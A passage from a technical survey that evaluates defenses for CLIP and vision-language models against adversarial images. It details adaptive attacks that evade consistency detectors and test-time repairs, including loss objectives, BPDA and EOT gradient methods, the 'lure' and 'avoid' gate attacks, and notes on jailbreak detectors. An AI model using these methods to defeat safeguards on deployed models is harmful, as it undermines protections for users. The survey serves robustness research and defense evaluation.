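log p(z) ≈ −‖predicted noise − actual noise‖²,

leaving out a constant. The prior should predict the noise more accurately if the embedding underneath resembles those of real images, so CLIPure-Diff changes the embedding to reduce the error. The correction can differ from one kind of image to another because the prior has learned from many of them. In one CIFAR-10 example, an attack made CLIP label an aeroplane as a truck, and CLIPure-Diff brought the embedding back to "airplane". The text in this variant is just as uninformative as in CLIPure-Cos, so the repair depends on what the prior has learned.

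### CLIPure's reported accuracy and speed

Zhang and colleagues tested both variants with the gradient-based part of AutoAttack. They have since acknowledged that a programming setting kept the attack from computing correct gradients through the purification steps, so the robust accuracies for CLIPure are inflated. The error doesn't affect clean accuracy or speed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean and robust at 8/255 | ImageNet, clean and robust at 4/255 | Time per CIFAR-10 image |
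|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 95.2%, 0.0% | 74.9%, 0.0% | 0.36 ms |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6%, 91.1% | 76.3%, 72.6% | 0.41 ms |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2%, 88.0% | 73.1%, 65.0% | 10 ms |
| LM-EDM | 87.9%, 71.7% | 69.7%, 18.7% | 250 ms |
| DiffPure | 90.1%, 71.3% | 71.2%, 44.4% | 2,220 ms |

LM-EDM and DiffPure purify pixels without text. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the best earlier purifier scored 71.7%, and RDC, a classifier built from a diffusion model, scored 75.7%. Zhang and colleagues present the purifier's score as the previous best. On ImageNet, the previous best was 59.6%, from adversarially trained classifiers.

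DiffPure's 44.4% on ImageNet is also much lower than the 73.0% that Lei and colleagues measured at the same budget. The tests used different classifiers, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the attack in the 44.4% test accounted for the purifier.

CLIPure-Cos is faster than DiffPure because it runs CLIP once and then does ten short calculations on the resulting embedding, while DiffPure runs a large network many times over the whole image. CLIPure-Diff is slower than CLIPure-Cos but still about 200 times faster than DiffPure, because an embedding is much smaller than an image.

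Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that uses text about the particular image. In the last five of the ten updates, they added a term that pulls the embedding towards the class that CLIP currently predicts. On 256 ImageNet images, this raised the robust accuracy of CLIPure-Diff by 2.2 points (about six images) and that of CLIPure-Cos by 0.5 points (about one image). The predicted class is a pseudo-label, which carries the same risk as in Self-Calibrated Consistency. The gains would also need to be retested with a working attack.

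### Denoising instructions and a learned prefix

The text that guides purification can also be an instruction instead of a description. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense for captioning and question answering that uses text first to instruct the purifier and then to change the user's question.

The purifier is based on InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions. Zhu and colleagues trained it further on pairs of adversarial and clean images. The instruction was always "Remove the adversarial noise while preserving original image details". Like CLIPure's blank prompt, this is clean text that contains no information about the picture's contents.

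The instruction alone is not enough to purify an image well. Zhu and colleagues compared the original InstructPix2Pix with their trained version on the same task. The average similarity between the embeddings of purified and clean images was 0.50 with the original and 0.84 with the trained version. Since the instruction's wording never changed during training, the network may have learned to denoise every image regardless of the instruction.

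The second part is a prefix, a short piece of text that CoDefend puts before the user's question. To create training examples, Zhu and colleagues searched for words that made BLIP or BLIP-2 more likely to answer correctly when shown a purified image. The search replaced one token at a time and kept the most promising versions. They then trained LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model, to write prefixes for new questions.

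It is not entirely clear whether the prefix is clean text. In the training formula, the language model receives only the question, so an altered image couldn't affect the prefix. But the published algorithm also lists the purified image as an input. If the model uses that image, any part of the attack that survives purification could influence the prefix.

Zhu and colleagues first trained and tested CoDefend on the same four kinds of attack. It cut the success rate of targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong caption, from between 74% and 100% to 0%. DiffPure did the same, so a defender doesn't need text to stop these attacks. The defenses differ in the quality of the resulting captions and answers. For BLIP-2 under BARD, a targeted attack, the caption score, which measures similarity in meaning, was 61.5 without a defense, 72.5 with DiffPure, 73.0 with the new purifier and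 74.6 with the purifier and prefix together. BLIP-2 scores 93.1 on clean images.

In the same test, the share of questions answered correctly rose more, from 31.3% without a defense to 46.9% with DiffPure, 62.5% with the new purifier, and 65.6% with the purifier and prefix together. But the percentages in these experiments are consistent with test sets of only 18 to 32 images, so the last increase amounts to one more correct answer out of 32. Over all seven combinations of model and attack, the prefix added seven correct answers out of 193.

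A second experiment used larger test sets and was harder. Zhu and colleagues trained CoDefend only on BARD and then tested it on three other attacks:

| Model and attack | No defense | DiffPure | New purifier | New purifier and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 50.4% | 44.5% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| BLIP, BSA | 61.8% | 50.4% | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| BLIP, Transfer | 53.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% | 82.7% |
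| BLIP-2, Transfer | 37.1% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, Transfer | 66.9% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The purifier helped in every case, though only slightly in some. The prefix lowered accuracy in all three tests with BLIP. It cancelled the benefit of purification against VLAttack, and against BSA it left BLIP less accurate than with no defense. BARD targets BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, so prefixes learned from BARD images may suit those models better than BLIP. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would do better without the prefix on BLIP.

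CoDefend damages clean images less than DiffPure does. It lowered caption scores by 4% to 6% on BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, compared with 10% to 17% for DiffPure. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the purifier, since adding the prefix changed the scores by less than 0.2 points.

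## Do the detectors hold when the attacker also optimizes for agreement?

Most published detection rates for text-based detectors come from attacks that were not designed to pass the detector's consistency check, and the images failed it for that reason. An adaptive attacker looks for an image that both makes the victim model give a wrong output and gets a normal consistency score.

### One objective with two aims

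MirrorCheck has an image generator draw a new picture from the victim model's caption, then compares the embeddings of the new picture and the suspect one. Fares and colleagues describe the adaptive attack on it as a search for the perturbation δ that solves

minimize L_task(x + δ) + λ · L_detect(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

L_task is small when the victim model gives the output the attacker wants, and L_detect is small when the image passes the check. For MirrorCheck, L_detect is 1 minus the similarity of the two pictures. The weight λ determines how much passing the check matters. With λ = 0, this is an ordinary attack. If λ is too large, the search may produce an image that passes the check only because the model still describes it correctly.

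Multi-Shield refuses to answer if CLIP and an image classifier pick different classes. To attack it, Villani and colleagues use a constraint instead of adding a second term to the loss. The attacker minimizes the task loss subject to R(x + δ) ≤ 0, where R is the rejection score, so CLIP must rank the classifier's wrong class first.

An attack succeeds only if the same image both fools the model and passes the check. Suppose that 90 of 100 attacked images fool the model and 60 pass the check. Between 50 and 60 images do both, but the two rates don't show exactly how many, so evaluators should count those images directly.

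### Why the attack needs special gradients

Projected gradient descent relies on measuring how a slight change to each pixel would affect the objective. Captions interfere with this because they consist of whole words. A tiny pixel change usually leaves every word the same, so the generator draws the same picture and the measured effect is zero. A larger change can flip "cat" to "dog" and make the score jump, but the zero measurements don't show which direction leads there. The attack can therefore fail even against a weak detector.

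*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a method for systems that contain a discrete step. The evaluator runs the real system to compute the score but replaces the discrete step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For MirrorCheck, Fares and colleagues trained a small network that translates the captioning model's internal features into the features the image generator uses, without going through words.

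An inaccurate stand-in weakens the attack and makes the detector look stronger. Fares and colleagues trained theirs on 34,000 clean ImageNet images, then checked that the pictures the generator made from its output showed the right contents. But an attack moves the captioning model's features away from those of ordinary images, and the stand-in may be less accurate on the shifted features.

Randomness in a defense causes a different problem, because the gradient from a single run can point the wrong way. The stochastic version of MirrorCheck draws its image encoders at random for each input and adds a little one-time noise to their weights. The same pixel change might then raise the similarity by 3 units in one run, lower it by 2 in the next and raise it by 2 in another. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs. Averaging the three runs here gives a rise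 of 1 unit. Carlini and Wagner did much the same when they optimized their images to fool many randomized networks at once.

BPDA and EOT don't guarantee a strong attack, so evaluators also need ways to notice a weak one. An attacker can always set λ to zero in the objective and use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack can't be easier to detect than the ordinary one. If a detector scores higher against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one, the optimization has probably failed or the test is too small. Evaluators can also raise the perturbation budget. With no limit on pixel changes, an attacker could replace the cat with a real photo of a dog, which would match its caption. If a detector still catches most attacks at a very large budget, the attack is probably badly designed.

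### Do the two aims conflict?

Fares and colleagues argue that the attacker's aims contradict each other, because a false caption requires a large change of meaning, and a large change lowers the similarity score. If a picture of a cat gets the caption "a dog on a sofa", the generator will draw a dog that doesn't look like the cat in the original picture.

A person would notice the mismatch, but MirrorCheck compares embeddings, which the attack can change. In the earlier two-class example, "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), and the attack moves a picture of a cat from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the pictures drawn by the generator have the same embeddings as the words:

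| Suspect picture | Its embedding | Redrawn picture | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched cat | (0.8, 0.6) | Cat, (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Attacked cat, encoder not fooled | (0.8, 0.6) | Dog, (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Attacked cat, encoder fooled | (0.6, 0.8) | Dog, (0, 1) | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.7, MirrorCheck catches the attack if its encoder still represents the picture as a cat. If the attack has fooled the encoder too, the score is the same as for an untouched picture. The attacker can fool the model and pass the check at once because small pixel changes can alter how both networks represent the picture without changing what it shows to a person. Attacked images can score as high as clean ones even without an adaptive attack. In one of Fares and colleagues' tests, a CLIP encoder gave attacked images an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for clean ones.

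The argument therefore holds only if the encoders still represent meaning correctly under attack. MirrorCheck uses several encoders because, Fares and colleagues reason, one perturbation can't usually fool them all, so at least one will reveal the mismatch. But MirrorCheck averages their scores, so one low score may not be enough to flag the image. If four encoders give 0.8 and one gives 0.6, the average is still 0.76. The encoders in the adaptive tests were also all versions of CLIP or OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. Their training is similar, so a perturbation that fools some of them may well fool others.

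MirrorCheck's use of a caption derived from the image also helps the attacker. The caption changes with the image, so the attacker can use any false caption if the picture generated from it matches the altered image's embedding. If the defender instead compared the victim model's answer with clean text, such as a photographer's caption that says "cat", an attacker who can change only the pixels couldn't make the answer "dog" agree with that caption.

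### MirrorCheck's two adaptive tests

Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck against adaptive attacks twice and got very different results. Accuracy here is the share of all images, clean and attacked, that the detector classifies correctly.

| | Main test | Supplementary test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's objective | A wrong caption, plus a weighted detection term | Two similarity terms with equal weight |
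| Encoders in the detector | 1 to 10, drawn at random from a set of 10 | 1 to 5, fixed |
| What the attacker knows | All ten encoders, but not which ones the detector will draw | All the encoders, all but one, or all but two |
| Number of images | 10 image-target pairs, averaged over three runs | Not stated |
| Accuracy | About 95% with 3 encoders and little or moderate noise, over 98% with 7 or more encoders | 55% to 75% without noise and 50% to 85% with it, if the attacker knows all the encoders |

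In the supplementary test, the attacker's objective has two terms. One pulls the image's embedding towards a picture generated from the target caption, and the other pulls it towards a picture generated from the model's current caption. If the attack works, both pictures show the same thing, so the two terms reinforce each other. The main test's task term can take a similar form, so the difference in objectives may not explain much of the gap between the two tests' results.

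The attacker's knowledge matters more, at least when the detector has few encoders. These are the full results of the supplementary test:

| Encoders | No noise: all known | One unknown | Two unknown | With noise: all known | One unknown | Two unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | – | 50% | 90% | – |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
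| 4 | 65% | 65% | 85% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 85% | 85% | 90% | 80% |

The attacker used an OpenCLIP model in place of any encoder they didn't know. When the defense used only one encoder, hiding it raised accuracy from 55% to 90%. Hiding one of three, four or five encoders made no difference without noise. Relying on this secrecy would be risky because the encoders are public models and an attacker could try the most popular ones. One-time noise is a better secret because the defender replaces it for every image.

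An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing if half the images are clean. With the same split, a detector that passes 90% of clean images catches only 20% of attacked ones if its overall accuracy is 55%, and 60% if its accuracy is 75%. Fares and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy remains high even when the attacker knows every encoder.

Both tests are probably too small for precise conclusions. A detector that catches only 74% of attacks would still catch all ten about once in 20 tests, so ten pairs can't establish a detection rate near 98%. Every percentage in the supplementary test is a multiple of 5, which suggests that each is based on about 20 images. The apparent benefit of noise, usually 10 points, would then come from two images.

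The main test, which used UniDiffuser as the captioning model, also fails the check with λ = 0. MirrorCheck's accuracy was 91% to 92% with seven or ten encoders against an ordinary transfer attack, which is computed on an image encoder that stands in for the captioning model. Its accuracy was over 98% against the adaptive attack, so the adaptive attack was easier to detect. The small sample, an inaccurate stand-in for the caption, or too few random draws in the averaging could explain this. The adaptive attack also used only one image generator, although the stochastic version of MirrorCheck can choose from several.

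The supplementary test is better evidence about fixed encoders, because its attack found images that passed. No comparable result exists for the random draw from ten encoders, so that version could be considerably stronger. More noise isn't necessarily better. At the highest noise level in the main test, accuracy was 71% with one encoder and reached 99% only with ten, probably because strong noise also disturbs the defender's own measurements.

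Fares and colleagues reply that evading MirrorCheck made the attack weaker. The average similarity between the victim model's captions and the attacker's target captions was 0.73 for the ordinary transfer attack and between 0.60 and 0.67 for the adaptive ones. This suggests some conflict between evading the check and producing the target caption. But the conflict matters only to an attacker who wants a particular caption, since any false caption is enough for one who just wants the model to be wrong. The average also doesn't show how many images both fooled the model and passed the check. If more encoders made the conflict harder to escape, similarity should fall as the defender adds them, but it was 0.60 with one encoder, 0.67 with four and 0.64 with five.

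### Multi-Shield against an attacker who fools both models

The adaptive attacker can't change the class names in Multi-Shield's prompts but can choose any wrong class that CLIP and the classifier might agree on. Villani and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both models and the prompts, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. As before, refusals count as correct.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy alone | With Multi-Shield, defense-unaware attack | With Multi-Shield, adaptive attack | Refused under adaptive attack |
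|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest adversarially trained | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, weakest adversarially trained | 10.3% | 88.7% | 17.4% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet, strongest adversarially trained | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% | 2.8% |

Multi-Shield detects almost nothing under this attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, refusals fell from 91.8% of attacked images to 0.4%, so nearly all of the remaining 20.4% are images that still got the right label. Multi-Shield still helps because, for some images, the attack finds no wrong answer that both models accept.

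The benefit is small for adversarially trained classifiers. Under adaptive attack, Multi-Shield raised their robust accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 points on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it also lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, more than it gained under attack. An attacker who only wants the system to stop answering can still use the ordinary attack, which makes Multi-Shield refuse most images.

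Multi-Shield did much better on some other datasets. These are the robust accuracies under adaptive attack for three undefended classifiers, which scored between 0% and 1.1% alone:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 71.3% | 67.3% | 39.2% |
| Food-101 | 74.4% | 65.4% | 27.9% |
| Oxford Pets | 28.4% | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| STL-10 | 61.2% | 51.5% | 17.2% |

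The ViT-B/16 classifier has the lowest score on every dataset. It is a vision transformer, like the image encoders in the CLIP models that Villani and colleagues used, whereas the other two classifiers are convolutional networks. Networks with similar designs may share weaknesses, which would make it easier to find one perturbation that fools both, so a defender should probably choose a classifier that differs from CLIP as much as possible.

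The scores of 67% and 71% on Caltech-101 are surprisingly high, though. AutoAttack, the attack used here, reduces the classifiers' accuracy to almost 0% and the CLIP models' to exactly 0% when it targets them separately. By Tramèr's argument that a robust detector implies a robust classifier at half the budget, these scores imply a classifier that gets about two thirds of Caltech-101 images right at 4/255. That would be remarkable for two networks without any adversarial training. The attack may instead have been too weak to fool the classifier while satisfying the constraint. This is hard to rule out because Villani and colleagues don't explain how they built the constraint into AutoAttack, and they report adaptive results for only one budget.

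Multi-Shield still withstood adaptive attacks better than detectors without text. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, it scored 0.3 to 8.1 points higher than Deep Neural Rejection. This advantage could come from the attacker having to fool a second network rather than from the text.

### The response profile against detector-aware attacks

The detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far checks whether an image's similarities with 70 general prompts form a normal pattern. The figures below are areas under the curve for CLIP models with the same type of image encoder.

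| Attack | CIFAR-10, defense-unaware | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, defense-unaware | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

At 98.9%, the detector rates a random clean image as more suspicious than a random attacked one in about one of 90 comparisons. At 82.4%, this happens in about one of six. On CIFAR-10, the order of the attacks also reverses. The flow attack was the easiest to detect when the attacker ignored the detector and the hardest when the attacker accounted for it. Good results against existing attacks are therefore a poor guide to which attack will be hardest to detect once attackers adapt.

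Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran the same kind of test on four detectors that use only the geometry of image embeddings, such as the distance to the nearest clean images. The best averaged 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on STL-10, while the response profile averaged 79.3% and 83.8%. The profile is harder to evade, but this may be because it uses shifted and blurred copies of the picture rather than because of the prompts.

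Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't give the detector-aware attack's objective, the detector's true positive rate on these attacks, or the number of images that still fooled CLIP. If the attack gave little weight to evasion, a better one could lower the scores further. If many images no longer fooled CLIP, the scores may make the detector look worse than it is, because missing a harmless image does no damage.

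### Detectors without a known adaptive test

No adaptive test of CIDER, VALD or FlowGuard appears to have been published. CIDER flags an image if denoising makes it much less similar to the user's question. *Defending Jailbreak Attack in VLMs via Cross-modality Information Detector* (Xu, Qi et al., 2024), an earlier version of the CIDER paper, tested it only against existing jailbreak attacks. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that keeps the image's similarity to the question almost unchanged during denoising. Xu and colleagues found that many adversarial images could still jailbreak the model after denoising, even though they weren't designed to. Part of the attack can evidently survive denoising, but it is unknown whether enough can survive to keep the change in similarity below CIDER's threshold.

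VALD compares altered copies of an image. Kadvil and colleagues call M-Attack adaptive because it accounts for crops, but nobody optimized it against the whole defense. A perturbation that survives all of the alterations would serve both of the attacker's aims, since it would help the image pass the first stage and also corrupt the captions that VALD needs for its repair. The mixture of alterations makes such a perturbation harder to find, but EOT is designed to handle this kind of variation.

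FlowGuard compares a model's predictions with and without the image. Yeon and colleagues call the attacks in their tests unseen because FlowGuard learned from harmless inputs, not because the attackers knew about FlowGuard. If the attacker can change only the image, the prediction from the question alone gives FlowGuard a clean reference that MirrorCheck lacks. But in a jailbreak the attacker usually writes the question too, and can then influence all three predictions.

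## Do the repairs hold when the attacker knows about them?

The scores of the counterattack defenses, such as TTC's robust accuracy of 39.2%, come from tests in which the attacker didn't know that the defender would change the image. An attacker who knows can run the same repair and search for pixel changes that survive it. Researchers have published few tests against such attackers, and the defenses score far lower in them.

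### The usual test

Most evaluations of these defenses have three steps:

1. The evaluator computes adversarial images on plain CLIP, with full access to its weights.
2. The defense processes the finished images.
3. The evaluator counts how many get the right label.

The attack never receives the defended system's answer, so it can't adjust to the defense. Xing and colleagues tested TTC in this way.

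*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) adds a gate to existing defenses. The gate adds strong random noise to an image, up to 24/255 per pixel, and measures how far the image's embedding shifts. Attacked images shift more than clean ones under noise this strong, whereas they shift less under weak noise, which is the "false stability" that TTC looks for. If the shift exceeds 0.85, the system applies a defense such as TTC; otherwise it uses plain CLIP. Across eight datasets, replacing TTC's own gate with this one raised average accuracy on clean images from 61.7% to 73.2%, while average accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 70%.

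All of these attacks targeted plain CLIP. The paper also lists an attack with EOT, which averages gradients over random runs, but plain CLIP gives the same answer every time, so there was no randomness to average out. An attacker who knew about the gate would try to keep the shift below 0.85, because the image would then go to plain CLIP, which got only 0.01% of attacked images right.

One result in the same paper suggests that the usual test is easy to pass. Malik and colleagues added random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no counterattack and no gate. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.01% to 60.5%, while clean accuracy fell by about 11 points. TTC reached 69.7% on attacked images, so noise alone achieved most of its gain. Xing and colleagues had found noise almost useless, but they used only 4/255.

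The usual test also distorts comparisons with adversarially trained models. If a defender retrains CLIP on adversarial images, the whole defense is in the weights, so an attacker who has the weights can attack all of it. TTC's attacker also has the weights, but TTC's counterattack isn't in them. TTC's score of 39.2% and the best retrained model's 28.8% were therefore measured against attackers with different knowledge of the defense.

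### Is an unaware attacker realistic?

In an appendix, Malik and colleagues defend this protocol as a realistic deployment scenario, in which attackers can download the pretrained model but don't know what the defender has added. They are right that such attacks are likely, because CLIP is public and many services build on it. An attacker who wants to fool several of these services at once may well compute one set of images on the public model. Adversarial images that already circulate online were also made without knowledge of any particular service's defense. The usual test gives a fair estimate of protection against images like these.

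But anyone who can download CLIP to compute an attack can also download the code for TTC or for MAC, the counterattack that uses several altered copies of the image. The attacker doesn't need to know which defense a service uses, because there are only a few well-known options and the attacker can try images made for each.

Malik and colleagues also argue that the assumption suits their method because the gate uses noise only to detect attacks, while the defenses behind it work on the original image. But the problem remains because the gate controls whether those defenses run at all, which makes it an obvious target.

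A defense that depends on secrecy can be useful for a while, but it may protect less once attackers learn how it works. It is therefore a poor choice for a system that is hard to update, or one where a single successful attack does serious harm.

Researchers had already seen this happen with ordinary image classifiers. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-evaluated defenses that adapt at test time. Xing and colleagues cite this work as evidence that specially designed attacks can circumvent such defenses, and they list this vulnerability among the limitations of TTC.

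### How to attack a repair

An adaptive attacker includes the repair in the objective. Xing and colleagues write this down for TTC. Instead of raising the loss on the suspect image x, the attacker raises it on the image after the counterattack, φ(x). The difficulty is that φ(x) is itself the result of a search, and computing gradients through every step of it is expensive. They suggest replacing the search with a single step:

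φ(x) ≈ x + δ₀ + η ∇‖f(x + δ₀) − f(x)‖,

where f is CLIP's image encoder, δ₀ is random noise, η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to the noise. Their 2025 paper gives no results for this attack.

*ATAC* does report results, both for TTC and for its own method. Both defenses have a gate that decides whether to intervene, and ATAC's opens when τ, the measure of how well the shifts of its altered copies line up, exceeds 0.85. The attacker can deal with this gate in two ways:

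- The "lure" attack opens the gate and makes the correction produce a wrong label. It maximizes L(corrected embedding) + τ, where L is the classification loss.
- The "avoid" attack keeps the gate closed and fools plain CLIP. It maximizes L(original embedding) − τ.

A gate that is either open or closed gives no useful gradient, so the attacks replace it with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^(−40(τ − 0.85))). This gate is 12% open at τ = 0.80 and 88% open at τ = 0.90, so the attacker can tell which direction opens it. The same two strategies work against TTC, but its gate opens when the shift under weak noise is small.

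The lure attack can work with an image that plain CLIP labels correctly, because only the label after the correction counts. ATAC also multiplies the average difference between the copies and the original by 7, so an attacker who can change that average by 0.05 changes the correction by 0.35. The "cat" and "dog" versions of the picture in the earlier two-class example were only 0.28 apart.

### What the adaptive tests found

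The figures below are robust accuracies at a budget of 4/255, averaged over six datasets. All the attacks took ten steps. "Not tested" means not tested in *ATAC*.

| Defense | Defense-unaware attack | Lure attack | Avoid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| ATAC | 79.7% | 7.7% | 24.6% |
| R-TPT | 28.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Self-Calibrated Consistency | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
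| MAC | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each dataset. They differ by up to three points from the paper's printed averages, which don't match its own rows.

Under the lure attack, TTC's score fell from 16.5% to 1.1%, with 0% on Oxford Pets and Stanford Cars. A different counterattack budget may explain part of the fall, since the 16.5% comes from a version with 4/255, while the appendix lists 2/255 for these tests. Still, a score of 1.1% leaves little doubt that the defense failed.

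*ATAC* describes its result as "nontrivial robustness" and says that it surpasses other test-time defenses, though it supports this second claim only with a comparison to TTC. The robustness is nontrivial in the sense that 7.7% is more than undefended CLIP's 0.05%, but more than nine tenths of the protection disappeared. An attacker can also choose the stronger of the two attacks, so the defender cannot rely on the 24.6%.

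The true figure could be lower still. Changing the attack's objective from "avoid" to "lure" cut ATAC's score by two thirds, and another objective might cut it further. The attack also used only ten steps, which is few when it has to control a gate, five altered copies and a label at once. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 240 images per dataset. That is enough to establish a fall of 72 points, but not to rank defenses that differ by two or three points.

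*ATAC* counts the attacker's computing time as another advantage of its defense, because attacks on ATAC take 0.65 seconds per image and attacks on TTC take 0.11 to 0.15. The extra time is hardly an obstacle, since an attacker could still prepare more than 5,000 images in an hour.

ATAC looks better when compared with adversarial training. The best of the retrained CLIP models in the same paper averages 7.6% on these six datasets against an attacker who knows its weights and therefore its whole defense. ATAC does about as well under the lure attack, at 7.7%, and its clean accuracy is 57.3%, compared with 34.1% for the retrained model. If ATAC kept its 7.7% under stronger attacks, it would offer the same protection as retraining with much higher accuracy on clean images. TTC, at 1.1%, would offer less protection than retraining, although it ranks higher on the usual test.

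The scores given earlier for Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC; Liu and colleagues) and MAC (*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*) come from attacks on plain CLIP, so they can't be compared with the adaptive results.

SCC and MAC would both complicate an adaptive attack, because they use random copies of the image, which the attacker would have to average over, and contain an inner search like TTC's. But MAC has no hard gate, so the attacker would not need to build a smooth substitute for one.

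### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

An attack can have a low success rate because the model is robust or because of gradient masking, which makes the attack's gradients useless, as can happen with MirrorCheck's captions. With gradient masking, images that fool the model may exist well within the budget, but the attack can't find them.

Evaluators can look for several signs:

- **Robust accuracy exceeds clean accuracy.** An attacker may always leave a picture unchanged, so a good attack can't produce more right answers than no attack.
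- **A larger budget doesn't lower the score.** Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a large one.
- **A cruder attack does better.** If random guessing, or images made for a different model, fool the system more often than a gradient attack with full access, the gradients are probably misleading.

ATAC's results in the usual test show the first two signs. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy (86.3%) was higher than its clean accuracy (52.7%). On another set of six datasets, its average robust accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.7% when the attack budget was raised from 4/255 to 127.5/255. The larger budget is half the full pixel range, so an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the classes apart. An attack that leaves 88.7% of the labels right has therefore plainly failed to find most of the images that would fool the system.

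The gradients were accurate, but they were computed on plain CLIP instead of the defended system, so this isn't gradient masking in the strict sense. *ATAC* attributes the effect to information about the true class that a standard attack leaves in the image. In a table of scores, this problem looks the same as gradient masking, and in both cases the score doesn't measure robustness to the best available attack.

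Using a well-known attack doesn't solve this problem if the attack has the wrong target. *ATAC* also reports results for an extended version of AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks and one that uses no gradients. ATAC scored 59.3% at 1/255 and 60.2% at 4/255, so quadrupling the budget again made little difference.

MAC's scores also change little as the attack gets stronger. On Caltech101 it reached 82.0% against a single-step attack at 1/255 and 80.6% against 100 steps at 4/255. In Xing and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the retrained CLIP model fell from 28.8% at 1/255 to 7.0% at 4/255. A robust defense could in principle produce scores as steady as MAC's, but so could an attack computed without the defense in place.

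### Does CLIPure's result hold?

CLIPure has the highest published scores of the purifiers that use text. Zhang and colleagues attacked the whole system, which is a better test than attacking CLIP without the defense. But a programming error, which they later acknowledged, gave the attack wrong gradients, so the scores aren't evidence that CLIPure withstands an attacker who knows about it.

Attacking a repair with correct gradients may not be enough to show whether it holds. The large updates of CLIPure-Cos swing the embedding back and forth, which can mislead even an attacker who has the exact gradient. The table uses the earlier two-class example, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), and shows what happens to a picture of a cat as an attacker moves its embedding towards "dog". The lead is the similarity with "cat" minus the similarity with "dog".

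| Embedding before purification | Lead of "cat" before purification | Lead of "cat" after ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60), untouched | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| (0.76, 0.66) | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| (0.66, 0.76) | −0.10 | −0.78 |
| (0.60, 0.80) | −0.20 | −0.70 |

The attacker wants to make the lead negative. On plain CLIP, each step towards "dog" lowers the lead, so the gradient directs the attack towards "dog". After purification, the first part of the same path raises the lead from 0.70 to 0.78. A gradient attack on the defended system would therefore move away from "dog", even though the label flips as soon as the embedding crosses the diagonal. The cruder attack, computed on plain CLIP, would keep moving towards "dog", cross the diagonal and succeed.

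This is gradient masking in the strict sense, and it would make CLIPure-Cos look robust even to an attack with no programming errors. The example shows that a retest should include images computed on plain CLIP and an attack that needs no gradients, as well as a corrected version of the original attack. The extra tests need little compute, because CLIPure-Cos takes hardly longer to run than CLIP alone. The example doesn't show how often the masking happens, since real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and many classes.

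CLIPure-Diff is harder to evaluate because the attacker has to average over its random noise and compute gradients through repeated runs of a diffusion model. This makes attacks slower and failed attacks harder to interpret.

*ATAC* describes CLIPure among earlier defenses but does not test it, so it provides no independent evaluation. The robustness of both CLIPure variants is best treated as unknown.

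### Does text make a repair harder to attack?

The text used in these repairs does little to hinder an attacker. Class prompts such as "a photo of a cat" are easy to guess and are the same for every image, so an attacker can run them through CLIP's text encoder once and treat the embeddings as constants. The adaptive attacks in *ATAC* take the prompt embeddings as input for this reason, as does an ordinary attack on CLIP's classification. CLIPure's blank prompt is also a constant.

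SCC relies more on the prompts, which determine both the pseudo-label and the direction of the counterattack. An attacker can therefore also target the pseudo-label, because a wrong one makes the defender's own perturbation reinforce the attack. The success of such an attack in practice depends on how well it survives SCC's warm-up and random copies.

R-TPT adapts the prompts to each image, so an attacker can't treat them as constants. But adapting the prompts improves accuracy very little, even in the usual test. Malik and colleagues measured 61.6% accuracy on attacked images when they only combined the predictions for altered copies of each image, giving more weight to the reliable ones, and 61.9% when they also tuned the prompts as R-TPT does.

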